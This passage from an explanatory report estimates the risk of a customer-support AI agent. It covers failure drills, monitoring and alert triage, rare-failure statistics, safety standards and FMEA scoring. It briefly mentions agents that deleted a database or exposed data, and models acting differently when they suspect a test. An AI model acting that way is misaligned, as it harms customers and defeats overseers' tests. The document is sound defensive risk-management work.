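A company can measure the chance and the delay with drills. For the bulk deletion, it could proceed as follows:

1. Add invented customers to the live database, clearly marked so that nobody confuses them with real ones.
2. Delete them at 500 an hour, using a login limited to those records. Start at random times, including nights and weekends, without telling the staff who would normally respond.
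3. Record when the deletion starts, when the first alarm goes off, when a person understands the problem and when that person stops the agent.
4. Watch some periods with no planted fault, to see how often staff raise the alarm for no reason.
5. Stop each drill after 63 hours, the length of the weekend in the earlier example, and record any that nobody noticed.

Someone should also confirm that each fault occurred. Two of Kraishan's four fault types took effect in only 71% and 74% of their trials, because in the rest the agent never called the affected tool. Counting those trials as missed faults would have made detection look worse than it was. Zhang and colleagues compared every faulty run with a fault-free run of the same input and kept the answers out of the logs that the models read.

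Suppose the company runs ten drills. Staff notice nine of them, after 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 6, 9 and 15 hours, and the tester ends the last after 63 hours, still unnoticed. The chance of noticing a failure is then 70% within six hours and 90% within 63 hours. The median delay is 3.5 hours, for a loss of $17,500, but the average delay is at least 10.6 hours, for a loss of at least $53,000.

The company should use the average to calculate its expected loss, because every extra hour costs another $5,000. The unnoticed drill accounts for more than half of that average. If the company left it out, the average would fall to 4.8 hours and the estimated loss to about $24,000. Ten drills are too few for a precise estimate, particularly of the long delays that matter most.

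The drill uses invented customers, who can't complain, so it may overstate the delay. In a real deletion, the support agent would handle about 684 sessions in the first six hours, and on average 0.5% of customers would be missing their records during that time. If every customer was equally likely to get in touch, about three or four sessions would involve a missing record, with a 97% chance of at least one. However, the support agent may simply tell these customers that no account exists. The company could fix this by alerting staff whenever someone with a valid order number has no customer record.

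Drills can reveal broken alarms as well as slow staff. Because of a mislabelled field, 67 automated checks in Wu's system had run no code but reported success for months. Wu discovered this only after deliberately introducing a fault that a new check should have caught.

### Dating past incidents

Drills only cover faults that someone has thought of. Past incidents can reveal others if the company records both when the cause began and when staff opened a ticket. It should also record who noticed the problem and when the harm became final.

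Wu studied 22 silent failures in the personal-assistant system between April and June 2026. They lasted from 13 hours to 60 days. The system had 4,286 software tests and 827 automated checks, but a person reading the output noticed about 70% of the failures. The tests did poorly partly because the sample excluded failures they caught early, which never became silent. Wu also found that noticing a silent failure typically took ten to a hundred times as long as repairing it.

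In the 60-day failure, the operating system blocked the backup job from writing to an external drive. It also blocked the tools Wu used to investigate, which returned empty results that the system recorded as normal. If the support agent's nightly backups failed this way for 60 days, all 30 stored copies would expire and a bulk deletion would be permanent. A drill should therefore include a failed backup.

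Wu's figures come from one system with an unusually attentive operator. They also leave out failures nobody has noticed yet, so the true average delay is probably longer. A company's own incident records omit these failures too.

*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) dated a wider set of public incidents and classed 19 of 36 as silent. The median time to detection was two hours for infrastructure failures and 30 days for evaluation failures. These figures are weak evidence because each group contains only a few cases, and the collection includes the UK Post Office's Horizon accounting system, which wasn't AI. Bajaj's definition also makes every evaluation failure silent.

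Fraud provides a larger set of cases in which someone actively hides the problem. ACFE's *Reporte a las Naciones 2026* (2026), a study by an association of fraud examiners, covers 2,402 cases. A typical fraud lasted 12 months before detection. Tips exposed 43% of the frauds, nearly three times as many as the next most common method. According to Porte Brown's *New Report Sheds Light on Recent Fraud Trends*, the median loss was $40,000 for frauds caught within six months and $1.12 million for those that lasted more than five years. Delay may not explain the whole difference, because long-running frauds may also be larger from the start. Still, a company that wants to hear about agent failures early should give customers and staff an easy way to report them.

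### Sorting alerts by severity

More monitoring also produces more false alarms. Suppose the support agent has ten data leaks and one bulk deletion in a year, and a monitor catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 1% of the other sessions. It would raise about 10 real alarms and 10,000 false ones. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) recommends using such monitors to rank runs for human review, not to replace it.

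Another option is to sort alerts by severity. Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026) tested this on a system that reads audit documents in *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*. They took their severity levels from the military standard described in the first section. They also drew on failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), an engineering method that usually scores how hard each failure is to detect.

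The researchers created synthetic documents for 120 fictional companies. They ran the system on a clean set for each company, and for 100 of the companies they also ran it on a set with one planted error, such as a wrong total or a mismatched supplier. This made 220 runs. The monitors produced 10,453 findings, which the software divided into two queues:

| Severity | Findings | What happened to them |
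|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 10,210 (97.7%) | Automatic tracking |
| Critical | 243 (2.3%) | Human investigation |

This greatly reduces the reviewers' work, but the monitors couldn't distinguish runs with planted errors from clean ones. The audit system had a serious defect that made it treat every document as an invoice, which set off one monitor about 46 times in every run. Without the clean runs, those alarms could easily have looked like successful detection.

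Most of the critical findings were also spurious. One monitor produced 220 of the 243 because the simulator had counted hidden files as missing documents. That leaves 23 for people to investigate.

Boston and colleagues used no production data, and their experiment doesn't test whether the severity grades were right. Each monitor had a suggested severity, set in advance, and the software sorted the findings by that grade. If a monitor's grade was too low, a serious case would have gone into the queue of 10,210 findings that nobody reads. For example, the support company might grade its "unusual message length" monitor as marginal because most long messages are harmless. If a message was unusually long because it contained another customer's records, the alert would go to the unread queue.

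It would be safer to base the grade on the action as well as the monitor, so that any alert about outgoing customer data goes to a person. The company should also have someone read a random sample of the marginal queue. If 1% of its findings were serious, a sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one.

### Deciding where to monitor most closely

Continuous monitoring costs money, so a company has to decide which agents need it. *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, which the non-profit Partnership on AI published in September 2025, offers a framework for this decision. Its authors come from universities, civil society and companies including OpenAI and Microsoft. The paper uses "real-time failure detection" to mean automated monitoring that flags problems while the agent is working, and then stops the agent or alerts a person.

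The need for such monitoring depends on three factors.

| Factor | Examples that call for more monitoring | Examples that call for less |
|---|---|---|
| Stakes | Access to sensitive personal data; tasks that affect health or safety | Scheduling; summarising |
| Reversibility | Payments; deleting data; sending messages | Work in a test environment |
| Affordances, or what the agent's design lets it do | Choosing and combining tools freely; memory that lasts between sessions | Predefined tools and workflows |

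The support agent needs close monitoring because it handles personal data, makes payments, deletes records and sends messages. But the framework is less useful for deciding what to monitor first within that agent. In its examples, refunds, deletions and messages all count as irreversible, although a restore test may show that the company can recover deleted records. The framework also sets no time limit for raising an alarm.

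Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) write in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* that monitoring has not kept up with deployment, for several reasons. Storing a record of every model call and tool call is expensive, and the records are often spread across companies that don't share them. AI monitors need their own computing power, and people have to review the alerts. In cybersecurity, where analysts face thousands of alerts a day, 71% report burnout. They also mention an internal agent at Meta that exposed sensitive data for two hours in March 2026 before anyone noticed.

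They mainly recommend matching monitoring to risk instead of to engineering budgets. Monitoring can also be made to use less compute. Anthropic cut the computing overhead of one set of safety filters from 23% to about 1% by running a lightweight check on everything and a more compute-intensive one only on what the first check flagged. With this design, a plausible mistake may pass the first check and never reach the better one.

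Srikumar and Nguyen also point to sampling, which network engineers use when they log one data packet in a thousand. Sampling would work well for the support agent's misfiled tickets but badly for its data leaks, because a log of one session in a thousand would have only a 1% chance of including any of the year's ten leaks. The company could instead log every outgoing message, refund and deletion in full and sample the rest.

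Companies have good reason to both restrict agents and monitor them. Srikumar and Nguyen argue, in reply to people who favor restrictions alone, that restrictions only work against failures that someone predicted. In the bulk deletion case, the cap limits the loss per hour, and monitoring determines how many hours the losses continue.

### Why detection does little for a data leak

Monitoring can't do the same for failure C. Nobody can make the message private again, so ψ is close to zero even if an alarm goes off within a second. Early detection can still reduce the harm somewhat, for example by giving the affected customer time to change a password or watch for fraud.

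The larger benefit is preventing repeats. If one software fault causes all ten leaks, finding and fixing it after the first prevents the other nine and saves $180,000, at $20,000 per leak. If the leaks have ten unrelated causes, fixing one doesn't prevent the others. To prevent the first leak as well, the company has to run the comparison of customer numbers before the message goes out, or have a person approve the message.

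## Estimating the chance of failures too rare to appear in tests

A company can learn from drills and restore tests what a bulk deletion would cost, but it also needs to know how often the agent would cause one. In the support example the rate is one in a million sessions. A real company wouldn't know that rate and would probably have only a test in which nothing went wrong.

### The rule of three

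Suppose the agent has a chance *p* of causing a bulk deletion in each session, and the sessions are independent. The chance that *n* sessions pass without a deletion is

(1 − *p*)^*n*

The higher *p* is, the less likely a clean test becomes. The usual upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean test would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = −2.996. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

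*p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

This is the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons reporting series of operations with no deaths, and gave it for *n* above 30.

If the company tests 10,000 sessions and sees no bulk deletion, the upper bound is 3 in 10,000. At a million sessions a year, that is 300 deletions, costing $900 million. At the true rate of one a year, the test would show no deletions 99% of the time, but at 100 a year it would still show none 37% of the time. A clean result is therefore only weak evidence that the rate is one a year rather than 100.

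Lowering the bound to one in a million takes 3 million sessions without a deletion, or three years of the agent's work. An agent whose true rate was one in a million would fail this test 95% of the time. An agent would have a 90% chance of passing if it deleted the database only about once in 28 million sessions.

The company may never get three years of comparable sessions. Pan and colleagues warn that changing the model, the prompt or a tool may invalidate earlier evidence. If the company updates the agent every two months, each version handles about 167,000 sessions, and a version with no deletions in those sessions could still have an underlying rate of 18 deletions a year.

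The bound is also a poor input to an expected loss calculation, because it is a worst case. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* (Quigley, Revie and Dawson) suggests 2 ÷ (5*n*) as a best estimate when no failures have occurred. For 10,000 sessions without a failure, this gives 40 deletions a year instead of 300. But both formulas depend only on the number of sessions, so an agent with no permission to delete anything would get the same estimate of 40.

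*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2022) argues that cautious upper bounds can lead to worse decisions later, and recommends using everything already known about the risk instead. For example, suppose the company also worries about a failure that would cost $1,000 and didn't occur in the test. At the upper bound of 300 a year, its expected loss would be $300,000, more than that of the ten data leaks that actually happen.

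### Butler and Finelli's argument

Butler and Finelli's 1993 paper *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* showed that this kind of testing quickly becomes impractical as the allowed failure rate falls. It considered software that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Software that just meets this limit fails on average once in 10 billion hours. A tester who ran 10,000 copies at once would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure, and a single failure gives only a rough estimate of the rate.

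Engineers had hoped to shorten the wait by fixing each bug they found and extrapolating the falling failure rate. For one experimental program, Butler and Finelli calculated that reaching the target would require removing 23 bugs, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

Another proposal was to run several separately written versions of a program and multiply their failure rates, which is valid only if the versions fail independently. Two versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours would then fail together once in 10 billion hours. But if they actually failed together once in 10 million hours, a century of testing would probably not reveal a joint failure. In an experiment with 27 versions of one program, joint failures were much more common than they would be if the versions failed independently.

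A company could make the same mistake with an AI reviewer. Suppose the support agent wrongly requests a bulk deletion once in 10,000 sessions, and the reviewer wrongly approves one in 1,000 ordinary requests. Multiplying the two rates gives one deletion in 10 million sessions. But if the misleading tickets that fool the agent also fool the reviewer 10% of the time, the actual rate is one in 100,000, or ten a year.

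Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly in use but run quickly in tests. If a system gets one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, even the one-in-a-billion target requires only 1.3 years of testing.

The support agent is closer to this exception than to an aircraft. Its target is one in a million, and the company can simulate sessions in parallel. Running 1,000 two-minute sessions at a time, it could complete 3 million in just over four days. A program can also check the results easily by counting the records left in the database.

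Making the simulated sessions varied enough is harder. The PocketOS agent deleted a database after it hit a credential mismatch, and three million simulated sessions without such a mismatch would not have revealed that danger.

### Testing the dangerous situations

A company that knows where the danger lies can manage with far fewer tests. Suppose the support agent can cause a bulk deletion only when a ticket asks it to clean up duplicate records, and one session in 10,000 involves such a ticket. By the rule of three, 300 clean tests with these tickets put the chance of a deletion below 1% for each clean-up. The bound for all sessions is then

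(3 ÷ 300) × (1 ÷ 10,000) = 1 ÷ 1,000,000

So 300 well-chosen tests give the same bound as 3 million ordinary ones, if both assumptions are right. If clean-ups are ten times as common as the company thinks, the bound rises to ten deletions a year. If a credential mismatch can also lead to a deletion, the tests provide no bound.

Pan and colleagues recommend this kind of accelerated testing for agents. A tester can run more tasks, feed the agent corrupted or hostile inputs, or make its tools fail. This helps find weaknesses, but the company can't calculate a failure rate until it knows how common those conditions are in normal use.

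Researchers have also applied the idea to the model itself. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, adjust a model's internal activations so that it gives harmful answers more often. They then correct for the adjustment by weighting each harmful answer:

Weight = probability in the original model ÷ probability in the adjusted model

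Suppose 50 of 500 answers from the adjusted model are harmful, and each is 1,000 times less likely in the original model. The estimated chance of a harmful answer from the original model is (50 ÷ 500) × (1 ÷ 1,000), or one in 10,000. Angell and colleagues estimated chances of about this size from 500 samples, and their method generally needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary testing.

Testing a model on only one answer per request can miss most of the requests that it sometimes answers harmfully. When researchers took one answer to each of 313 harmful requests from Llama-3.1-8B, an older open model, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of them. When they took 10,000 answers to each, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

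The method has two main drawbacks for the support company. It requires access to the model's internals, which companies that rent a model usually don't have. It also estimates the risk of a single request, and Angell and colleagues found that even innocent rewording could change that risk by several orders of magnitude. They studied written answers, not agents using tools. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) uses a related method with agents in mind, but it also works with one fixed prompt.

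Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) warn in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* that deliberately causing many severe failures may do harm even during an evaluation. A company should therefore run such tests on a copy of the database, with no route to live systems.

Models that suspect a test may also act differently in use, so even a well-aimed test can understate the risk.

### Extrapolating from the riskiest tests

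In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict failures that never occur in testing. For each test query, they estimate the chance *p* that the model responds with a given bad behaviour, either by repeating the query many times or by directly calculating the probability of a particular bad answer.

They then convert each chance into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln *p*), and take the ten highest. If *S* is the share of queries that score above ψ, extreme value theory suggests that the riskiest queries lie close to a straight line:

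ln *S* ≈ *a*ψ + *b*

The researchers fit *a* and *b* to the ten scores and extend the line. Setting *S* to 1 ÷ *n* gives the score that one query in *n* should exceed:

ψ = −(ln *n* + *b*) ÷ *a*

On such a line, −ln *p* shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the support company tests 1,000 situations. One in 100 has at least a 0.01% chance of leading to a bulk deletion, and one in 1,000 has at least a 0.1% chance. Over this tenfold step, −ln *p* falls by a quarter, from 9.2 to 6.9. If it keeps falling by a quarter with each tenfold step, the forecast is as follows.

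| Situations | Chance of a deletion in the riskiest one | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% | Measured |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | Measured |
| 10,000 | 0.6% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 2.1% | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 5.4% | Forecast |

The company would learn that a year's work probably includes a few quite dangerous situations, even if it had never seen a deletion.

Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to predict the riskiest of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. This is impressive for extrapolating that far, but imprecise for a budget. If an estimate of one bulk deletion a year could be ten times too high or too low, the expected annual loss could be from $300,000 to $30 million.

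The test and deployment queries in these experiments also came from the same source. Schwarzer and Niekum tried the method on real user prompts marked as toxic, and forecast the highest chance that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested.

They explain that the line fails if deployment includes a rare and dangerous kind of input that the test lacks. If scores on common inputs carry little information about the rare ones, no forecasting formula can fix this. For instance, the support agent's scores on ordinary tickets might not help predict how it reacts to an expired password.

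Schwarzer and Niekum propose fine-tuning the model instead, so that its riskiest common inputs are a better guide to its riskiest rare ones. In a game where a model has to keep a password secret, this reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. The approach looks promising, but a company can use it only if it can retrain its model and has examples of the rare inputs to train on.

### Asking experts for a range

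People who know the system have information that a test with no failures doesn't provide, such as whether the agent's login can delete a whole table. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) recommends collecting these people's judgements in a structured way, with calibration and explicit uncertainty. Calibration means checking an expert's ranges against known answers. If an engineer's "90% sure" ranges contain the true number only half the time, the ranges are too narrow.

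The clean test of 10,000 sessions can rule out some of the experts' answers. If there were 1,000 bulk deletions a year, the test would have had only a 0.005% chance of being clean. But it can't settle whether there is one deletion a year or one in ten years, because a clean test is almost equally likely at either rate (99.0% and 99.9%).

Suppose three engineers estimate one deletion every year, every ten years and every 100 years respectively. The ordinary average is 0.37 deletions a year, which gives an expected loss of $1.1 million a year. The geometric mean, which averages the orders of magnitude, is 0.1 a year, which gives $300,000. It isn't obvious which average is better, so the company should keep the whole range, from $30,000 to $3 million a year, and check whether its decision would change across that range.

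The main weakness of expert estimates is that experts get almost no feedback on rare failures. An engineer who accurately estimates how many tickets an agent will misfile may still badly misjudge the chance of a bulk deletion.

### Near misses and the injury record

A company might instead count near misses, which are much more common than disasters. According to the Open University's *Assessing risk in engineering, work and life*, Herbert Heinrich studied around 1,500 organisations and concluded in 1931 that workplaces have 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents without injury for every major injury. If that ratio held for agents, a company with 30 harmless accidents a month could expect a severe one about every ten months.

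Heinrich's ratio has weak support. Safety+Health's *Examining the foundation* reports objections by the safety writer Fred Manuele that Heinrich revised it without explanation and that nobody can check it because the original files do not exist. The general pyramid shape is more reliable. *Serious work accidents and their causes* (2015) notes that most countries' statistics show fewer serious accidents than minor ones. But this doesn't show that reducing minor accidents also reduces serious ones.

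*The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance* (Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues, 2020) analysed monthly records from ten construction companies and found no discernible association between the total recordable incident rate (TRIR) and deaths. TRIR is the number of recordable injuries and illnesses per 200,000 hours worked, with a deep cut and a death each counted as one. An injury or illness is usually recordable if it needs more than first aid.

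The study also found that 96% to 98% of the variation in the injury rate was random, and that predicting future rates reasonably well took at least 100 months of data. With such a noisy measure, and with deaths rarer still, the study could easily have missed a weak link between injuries and deaths. It also tested recorded injuries, not near misses. It is good evidence against using a company's injury rate to predict deaths, but weaker evidence that the two have nothing in common.

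Other figures show a similar pattern. ENR's *Civil Engineering Professor Challenges Conventional Wisdom on Measuring Jobsite Safety* reports that injury rates in construction fell over a decade without a corresponding fall in death rates. University of Waikato's *Dismantling the health and safety pyramid* cites US figures showing that accident-related insurance claims under $2,000 fell by 37% from 1997 to 2003, while those above $50,000 fell by only 7%. Rising medical costs may explain part of the difference by pushing some claims into higher bands.

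A likely reason is that minor and severe accidents often have different causes. Wolters Kluwer's *Classify a near miss on its potential for serious injury or fatality* describes a proposal to separately count near misses that could have killed or seriously injured someone. For the support agent, a blocked attempt to delete too many records is a near miss for a bulk deletion, but misfiled tickets are not, however many there are.

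Suppose the database blocks 20 attempts a year to exceed the cap of 500 records an hour, and tests show that the block fails once in 100 tries. The expected number of uncapped deletions is

20 × 1 ÷ 100 = 0.2 a year

or one every five years. This estimate uses events the company can count, but it has the same weakness as the AI reviewer example. If the block is more likely to fail in the very sessions where the agent goes wrong, perhaps because the agent has found another login, the true rate is higher.

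### Standards that don't ask for a probability

Some engineering standards avoid estimating how likely software is to fail. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes one that offers no guidance on certain prediction methods because they "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed".

IEC 62304, the international standard for medical device software, requires manufacturers to assume that the software will fail and to classify it by the harm that could follow: class A if no injury is possible, class B for a non-serious injury, and class C for death or serious injury. A higher class requires more thorough development and checking. Safeguards outside the software can lower the class.

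Under this approach, the company would assume that the support agent will attempt a bulk deletion. It would then ask whether the cap would work and whether staff could restore the records. A test of 10,000 sessions with no failures would not change the class.

The US military standard MIL-STD-882E still uses probability for mishaps in general, but it states that the failure probability of a single software function is very difficult to determine. For software, it instead combines the four severity levels from the first section with the software's degree of control to set a level of rigour for analysis and testing, from 1 (the most demanding) to 4.

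| What the software does | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acts with no chance for anyone to intervene | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Acts, but leaves time for an independent safeguard | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Issues commands that need someone or something else to complete them | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Only provides information for decisions | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Level 1 requires engineers to analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and to do in-depth safety testing. Level 4 requires only safety-specific testing.

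Without a cap, the support agent could delete $3 million worth of records in seconds. That would be a critical loss with no chance to intervene, so the agent belongs in level 1. With the cap, staff have time to act, and even the unnoticed weekend deletion would cost $315,000, a marginal loss, so the agent would move to level 3. The company can justify this change without knowing how often the agent goes wrong, but it does need to know that the cap works.

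A company can't decide how much to spend from severity alone, because a failure that happens every week gets the same severity level as an equally harmful one that happens once a century. Some standards still use probabilities. IEC 61508, a general standard for safety systems, recommends statistical testing, although it notes that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate. Touzet and colleagues found that all five industries they reviewed, including nuclear power and aviation, combine fixed guarantees against unacceptable events with probabilities for other risks.

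Gutfraind and Bier (2025), in *From nuclear safety to LLM security*, argue for relying mainly on safeguards that need no probabilities, such as layered defences and fail-safe designs. They say nobody can list everything that might go wrong with a system built on a language model, let alone estimate how often it will happen, particularly when attackers adapt. They accept that using measured frequencies may become more cost-effective as data accumulate. There is already enough data to do this for the support agent's misfiled tickets and wrong refunds, but there may never be enough for the bulk deletion.

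The military standard's rigour is also hard to apply to the language model itself. Engineers can read the code that enforces a deletion cap, but Touzet and colleagues point out that there is no complete blueprint of a trained model's internal logic. For an agent in level 1, engineers would therefore need to apply the most careful analysis to the ordinary software around the model, which controls its permissions, limits and backups.

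## Combining the measures into a ranking

The support company has to decide which of its four failures to work on first. Companies often rank failures by a score, and some common scores rank the bulk deletion last.

### The risk priority number

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) dates from 1949, and Ford brought it to the car industry in the 1970s, according to Barsalou (2022), in *Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority*. A team lists the ways a product or process can fail, with the cause and effect of each and the controls already in place. It then gives each failure three scores from 1 to 10. Severity is how bad the effect is, occurrence is how often the cause arises, and detection is how hard the failure is to notice. The product is the risk priority number, or RPN:

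RPN = severity × occurrence × detection

For the support agent, a team might reasonably choose these scores:

| Failure | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: misfiled ticket | 2 | 8 | 3 | 48 |
| B: wrong refund | 4 | 6 | 5 | 120 |
| C: one customer's data sent to another | 8 | 3 | 7 | 168 |
| D: bulk deletion | 10 | 1 | 4 | 40 |

The team would address the data leaks first and the bulk deletion last, even though the deletion accounts for 86% of the expected loss. Some car makers require their suppliers to fix any problem above a set RPN, although Barsalou advises against thresholds. With a threshold of 100, the company wouldn't have to address the deletion at all.

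The scores are ranks, so they don't show how far apart two failures are. A misfiled ticket (A) happens 20,000 times as often as a deletion (D), but its occurrence score is only eight times as high. The deletion costs 600,000 times as much, but its severity score is only five times as high. The scores understate both differences, and understate the difference in cost far more. Dropping the detection score, as some organisations do, doesn't help. Severity times occurrence is 16 for A, 24 for B and C, and 10 for D, which puts the deletion last.

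The formula also gives all three scores equal weight. Quality Digest (2020) compares a failure that can kill a customer but usually gets caught before shipment (10 × 8 × 3) with one that causes minor annoyance and almost always gets through (3 × 8 × 10). Both have an RPN of 240.

FMEA is still a good way to find failures and check which controls exist, but Barsalou notes that it handles combinations of events badly. For the support agent, FMEA would list a silent backup failure and a bulk deletion on separate lines, although the worst loss comes from both happening together.

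RPNs can also help compare controls against a common starting point. *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance* (Emert, Vallhagen Dahlgren and colleagues, 2026) scored 44 ways that proton therapy for cancer can go wrong. Checking a patient's treatment against machine logs reduced the total risk score by 40.3%, compared with 34.7% for physical measurements and 8.5% for an independent dose calculation. The methods worked best on different parts of the process, so the report recommends combining them. It also says the scores are not calibrated probabilities, and it discusses the poor reproducibility of RPNs and the problem of doing arithmetic with ranks.

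### The car industry's replacement

In June 2019, the American car industry group AIAG announced a new FMEA handbook, written with the German industry association VDA, that replaces the RPN with a table called Action Priority (AIAG, 2019). VDA's quality centre also describes the table as a replacement (VDA QMC, *AIAG and VDA-FMEA-Handbook*, 2023). A team looks up its three scores in the table to get a priority of High, Medium or Low. The table gives the most weight to severity, then occurrence, then detection.

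A High priority requires a repair or a strong written justification for not making one. For a Medium priority, the team should still do one or the other, and a Low priority requires no action.

This does not solve the support company's problem. In the version of the table that Barsalou reproduces, wrong refunds and data leaks are Medium, while misfiled tickets and the bulk deletion are Low. Any failure with an occurrence score of 1 is Low, even if its severity is 10.

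The table would still give a Low priority if the team changed the occurrence score to 2, because the detection score is only 4. The priority would be Medium with a detection score of 5 and High with a 7. Someone defending the table could argue for changing the occurrence score on the grounds that the team misused the scale. Barsalou says a low occurrence score may mean that the cause cannot happen, and the support agent's login can delete the database.

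Quality Digest explains that the older approach required attention to any failure with a severity of 9 or 10, regardless of its RPN. A company that uses Action Priority for its agents should keep that rule.

Action Priority may at least save work. Barsalou simulated 10,000 combinations of scores and found that 5,141 had an RPN of at least 100, while 3,199 had a High priority. Acting only on High priorities would mean 38% fewer repairs than acting on every RPN of at least 100, but acting on Medium ones as well would save nothing. The simulation made every score from 1 to 10 equally common, so the reduction at a real company could be quite different.

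### Cox's criticism of risk matrices

A risk matrix, a simpler method related to FMEA, sorts risks into a grid by frequency and severity. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) showed mathematically that typical matrices may correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. They can give the same rating to risks of very different sizes, or rate the smaller of two risks higher.

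Both problems appear in the scores from the second section, where the support team rated each failure from 1 to 5 for impact and likelihood. Multiplying the two ratings gives 5 for misfiled tickets, 10 for wrong refunds, 8 for data leaks and 5 for the bulk deletion. The deletion ranks below wrong refunds and ties with misfiled tickets, although its expected loss is 30 times that of misfiled tickets.

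Cox, as quoted by Wolters Kluwer, says matrices can be very useful when probability and consequence rise together, but "worse than useless" when one rises as the other falls. The support agent clearly fits the second pattern, since its more severe failures are rarer. This pattern may be common among agents, because a company would probably notice and fix a failure that was both frequent and disastrous.

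A company that wants simple scores can avoid much of this by rounding the cost and the yearly frequency to the nearest power of ten and adding the exponents, which is equivalent to multiplying the rounded amounts.

| Failure | Cost each time | Times a year | Sum of exponents | Approximate loss a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: misfiled ticket | 10¹ | 10⁴ | 5 | $100,000 |
| B: wrong refund | 10² | 10³ | 5 | $100,000 |
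| C: one customer's data sent to another | 10⁴ | 10¹ | 5 | $100,000 |
| D: bulk deletion | 10⁶ | 10⁰ | 6 | $1,000,000 |

The rounding is crude, but it ranks the deletion first and correctly shows that the other three are close together. Like any ranking by expected loss, it still requires a rough estimate of how often the deletion happens.

### Multiplying quantities instead of ranks

Nagaraj and Lee's formula from the first section multiplies the probability of a harmful action, the severity given harm and the blast radius. All three are in principle quantities, so their product is meaningful. Boston and colleagues also combine three factors (severity, probability and exposure) in their adaptation of FMEA to agents, but they sort the results into the military standard's categories.

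The probability term grows with the number of steps. Nagaraj and Lee write that when the chance of harm at each step is small, doubling the steps raises this probability "super-linearly", meaning that it more than doubles. In fact it slightly less than doubles. If *p* is the probability over a given number of steps, the probability over twice as many is

1 − (1 − *p*)² = 2*p* − *p*²

In the first section's example, doubling the number of steps from 12 to 24 nearly doubles the risk, from 4.7% to 9.2%. When an attacker has raised the chance of harm to 18% per step, the risk is 91% over 12 steps, and doubling the steps raises it only to 99%. The formula assumes that every step is equally risky, so risk could grow faster than these figures suggest if later steps were more dangerous, for instance because the agent builds on its own mistakes.

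For the bulk deletion, the severity term matters more. Suppose drills and restore tests show a 0.9 chance of noticing a deletion in time and a 0.8 chance of then restoring the records. Recoverability, ψ, is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and the expected loss is

1 deletion a year × 300,000 records × $10 × (1 − 0.72) = $840,000

This is much lower than $3 million, but the deletion is still the most expensive failure, at 64% of the new total of $1.32 million.

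| Failure | Place by RPN | Action Priority | Expected loss a year | Place by expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: misfiled ticket | 3 | Low | $100,000 | 4 |
| B: wrong refund | 2 | Medium | $180,000 | 3 |
| C: one customer's data sent to another | 1 | Medium | $200,000 | 2 |
| D: bulk deletion | 4 | Low | $840,000 | 1 |

The formula also helps in choosing which safeguard to improve first. Perfect detection would lower the deletion's expected loss to $600,000, while a restore that always worked would lower it to $300,000. Improving the restore is therefore the better first step, unless it is much more expensive than improving detection.

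The $840,000 is an average. In this simple model, the company recovers everything after 72% of deletions and loses $3 million after the other 28%. Better recovery would make the $3 million loss less frequent, but it wouldn't reduce its size.

A ranking of failures can also be a poor guide to which set of repairs to buy. Cox (2009), in *What's Wrong with Hazard‐Ranking Systems?*, showed that working down a priority list can conflict with choosing the best set of repairs when their benefits are uncertain but correlated. Repairs that overlap cause a simpler version of the same problem. Starting from no recovery at all, suppose the company can afford two of these:

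- The cap of 500 records an hour reduces the deletion's loss to about $53,000, using the average delay from the drills, and saves $2.95 million a year.
- Better detection and restoration reduce it to $840,000 and save $2.16 million.
- A check on outgoing messages stops nine of the ten data leaks and saves $180,000.

The cap and the message check are a better pair than the first two measures on a priority list, because with the cap in place, better recovery can save at most another $53,000.

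### Errors that the controls let through

Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, divide the expected loss differently:

Expected loss = P(failure) × P(harm, given a failure and the level of automation) × average severity of harm

The middle term is the chance that the system carries out a mistake before anyone stops it. Nagaraj and Lee's recoverability covers what happens after a harmful action. An approval step affects the middle term and a backup affects recoverability, so a company may want both. If the support agent tried to delete the database ten times a year and reviewers stopped nine attempts, the 0.72 recoverability would apply to the one deletion that went ahead.

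The formula assumes that mistakes do no harm unless the system carries them out, and that more automation doesn't change how often the system makes them. Srivastava and Sah acknowledge that the second assumption can fail, for example if an automated system handles more decisions and meets more unusual cases. They also assume that every mistake the system carries out does harm, so that they can equate the middle term with the chance of carrying out a mistake.

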